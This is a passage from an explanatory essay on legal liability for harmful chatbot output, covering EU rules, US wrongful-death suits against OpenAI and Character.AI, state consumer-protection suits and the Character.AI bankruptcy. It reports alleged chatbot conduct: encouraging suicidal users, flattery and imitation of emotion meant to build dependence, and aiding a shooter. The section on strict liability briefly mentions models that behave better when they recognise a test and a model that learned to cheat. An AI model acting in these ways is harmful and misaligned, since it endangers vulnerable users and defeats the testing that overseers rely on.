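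A company could also argue that a chatbot's reply is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old rules that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Anna would answer that the defect lies in the software that generated her reply, not just in its words. Her argument seems stronger than the newspaper reader's, because a chatbot's design determines what advice it gives each user, but European courts have not yet settled the question.

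### The AI liability rules that the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused a harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The withdrawal left a gap that the new product rules only partly fill. Suppose a letting agency uses a chatbot that racially abuses a prospective tenant. The agency did not make the chatbot, and the directive does not cover discrimination. The tenant may be able to sue under national law, but would not have the disclosure and presumptions that Anna would have.

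Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split over such rules on October 22, 2026. Socialist and Green members want to revive the rules, and the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. This doesn't answer the objection, because the Act gives regulators powers over companies but gives injured people no right to compensation.

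The split does not entirely follow party lines. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute named Axel Voss, who belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, among the members who see gaps in the law. Much of the recent debate is about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, so new rules might deal mainly with hacking and do little for people whom a chatbot abuses.

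### The American lawsuits

Most of the prominent lawsuits over harmful replies are in the United States. In November 2025, *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) listed six product liability suits, five against Character.AI and Google and one against OpenAI. By June 2026, more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

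The first important ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had marketed its chatbots to children, and that the chatbots encouraged inappropriate conversations and contributed to his death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including wrongful death, but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Conway also kept Google and the app's founders in the case.

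At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway therefore did not find that the chatbot had caused the boy's death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide whether it did.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did. The complaint says that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family alleges that OpenAI didn't end the conversations or alert anyone.

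These figures remain allegations until a court has tested them. If they are correct, they are strong evidence that OpenAI's software could recognise the danger, and they would help prove that a safer design was possible. Hundreds of flagged messages from one account would be hard to dismiss as false alarms, even though they do not explain why the model wrote what it did.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and encourage despair in another. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A court could ask when the company first knew this and what it did about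 it.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. The cases concern GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of the suits, in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

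A single judge in San Francisco now handles pretrial proceedings in these cases. In August he appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

New cases are still arriving, including that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father believes ChatGPT convinced the boy that he would suffer because of his good character. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026). A transcript can confirm that count, but the family will need other evidence to show how the conversations affected Mathias.

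### The states' lawsuits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has driven users to suicide and contributed to mass shootings. The state also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, and Texas sued OpenAI and Altman nine days later, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

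The eight October suits rest mainly on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe while it rushed out new models with too little testing. They also describe the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

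To support their deception claims, the states can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. The most useful evidence is marketing, internal warnings and test results. The states may not need to prove that a reply caused a particular death, let alone show which part of the model produced the reply. This makes their cases easier to prove in some respects, but any penalties may not compensate the families.

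### OpenAI's defences

A company can argue that it owed no duty to the person harmed. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is stronger when the victim never used the chatbot. It would be weaker if logs showed that the company's staff or software had identified a specific threat.

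The law on such duties is unsettled partly because Congress has not created one for chatbots. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a federal duty to protect children from foreseeable harm and to publish safety test results. Under such a statute, families would not have to argue in each case that a duty exists.

Companies also point to the user's conduct, as OpenAI did in Raine. Depending on the state, a user's own fault can reduce the compensation or rule it out. But a company can't easily call a use unforeseeable if its own filter has a category for it. Blaming the user is also less persuasive when the user is a child or in a mental health crisis, since safeguards are meant to protect such users.

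Free speech has been the most prominent constitutional defence. In Garcia, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects technology companies from liability for allegedly harmful speech, according to the slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Judge Conway was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the issue stayed open. The widow in the Florida State University case told the court in October that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

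Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It covers a social network quite well when a user posts an insult, but it fits a chatbot less well because the company's own system writes the reply. Stan writes that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but the company in Garcia relied on the First Amendment instead, so that case was not such a ruling. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) still expected the defence to come up in the OpenAI cases.

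OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a software-based service, because strict liability traditionally applies to products, not services. Conway took a middle position, allowing claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a similar trend in which courts ask whether a particular feature works like a product component or safety device. This helps plaintiffs even before trial, because they can demand documents about design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments.

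### Has anyone won?

No American court appears to have ruled, after hearing the evidence, that a chatbot company is liable for a death or physical injury. As recently as December 1, KQED reported that the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible. The table shows the latest known stage of each main case.

| Case | Most important ruling or event | Finding of liability |
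|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Most claims could proceed, then the parties settled | None |
| Raine and the related California cases | One judge now prepares them for trial | None |
| Lyons | The case need not wait for a related state case | None |
| Florida State University shooting | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit | None |
| Florida, Texas and eight other states | The states filed their suits between June and October 2026 | None |

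Lyons v. OpenAI concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked a federal judge to pause or dismiss the suit because a state court was already considering the mother's death. The judge refused in April 2026 because the state case might not settle every question about Soelberg's suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on procedure and did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

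Courts can also act before deciding who is liable. In another April case, a woman said ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked for about three weeks, until a further hearing. Such an order may help someone in immediate danger more than compensation years later.

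Some disputes over other kinds of output have ended in a decision. Air Canada lost a case over false information from its chatbot, while OpenAI won a 2025 defamation case in Georgia brought by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. Neither decision is much of a guide to cases involving suicide or violence, where causation is far harder to prove.

### When the company can't pay

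Even a successful claim is worth little if the company has no money. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed the bankruptcy on its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

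Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a bankrupt company. People with injury claims must file them with the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and they usually rank behind lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets. A buyer can often take over the assets without taking on the old claims. Law360 reports that Character Technologies planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney.

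For example, if $20 million were available for $50 million of debts of equal rank, each creditor would receive 40 cents on the dollar. If families then proved another $100 million in claims, each creditor would receive about 13 cents. The real figure could be lower, because lawyers and secured lenders are paid first, or higher if the auction raises more or insurance covers some of the claims.

Families may therefore depend on the other defendants. The pause does not automatically protect Google or the founders, and Conway's decision to keep them as defendants in Garcia could encourage other plaintiffs to sue everyone who contributed to a product. Having several defendants can help a claimant in this situation, because one of them may be able to pay.

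The sale also affects evidence. State attorneys general have asked the court to protect minors and users' privacy before the company sells its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. Deleting old chats would protect privacy but could destroy the best record of what the chatbot told a child. A court could protect both by preserving the chats under seal and giving them only to the people involved in a claim.

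### Does strict liability make explanations unnecessary?

A court may not need to know what happens inside a model if the company is liable for a defective chatbot however careful it was, and outside testers can show how the chatbot behaves. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for consumer software in 1996, partly because it avoids a long search for the person at fault. The tribunal in the Air Canada case also reached its decision without learning how the airline's chatbot worked.

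This argument is largely right about compensation. Anna could prove her case with the conversation, some replays of it and her medical records. Features and training-data attribution might help her expert decide what to test, but the court could assess the test without them. Strict liability also gives the company its own reason to find the cause, because it will have to pay again if the fault recurs.

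But replays and tests depend on the company's records. The provider may have withdrawn the model, and the fitness company may have changed its prompt several times since Anna's conversation. Without the old versions, an expert can only test a different product. A rule requiring companies to preserve the model version, prompt and filter scores after a serious complaint would help Anna more than an account of the model's neurons.

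Outside testing also misses rare faults. If testers run 3,000 independent conversations and see no harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an app with 10 million similar conversations a year would produce about 10,000 harmful replies. Testers can try more conversations or look for difficult ones, but some models behave better when they recognise a test. Examining the model's internals could reveal a fault that the tests did not trigger, as the toxic persona feature did in the model that had learned to cheat.

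Strict liability also leaves out many kinds of toxic output. An insult or a racist joke rarely causes an injury that product law covers, even if millions of people receive one. Regulators and discrimination law have to deal with these harms. A swap test of the filter or chatbot may be better evidence of them than any one person's experience.

Nissenbaum also distinguishes between paying for harm and answering for it. A company's insurer can pay a claim without anyone at the company explaining why it released a dangerous product. The settlement in Garcia may have compensated the family, but it ended the case before a court could hear evidence about what Character Technologies knew, what it tested and who decided to offer its chatbots to children.
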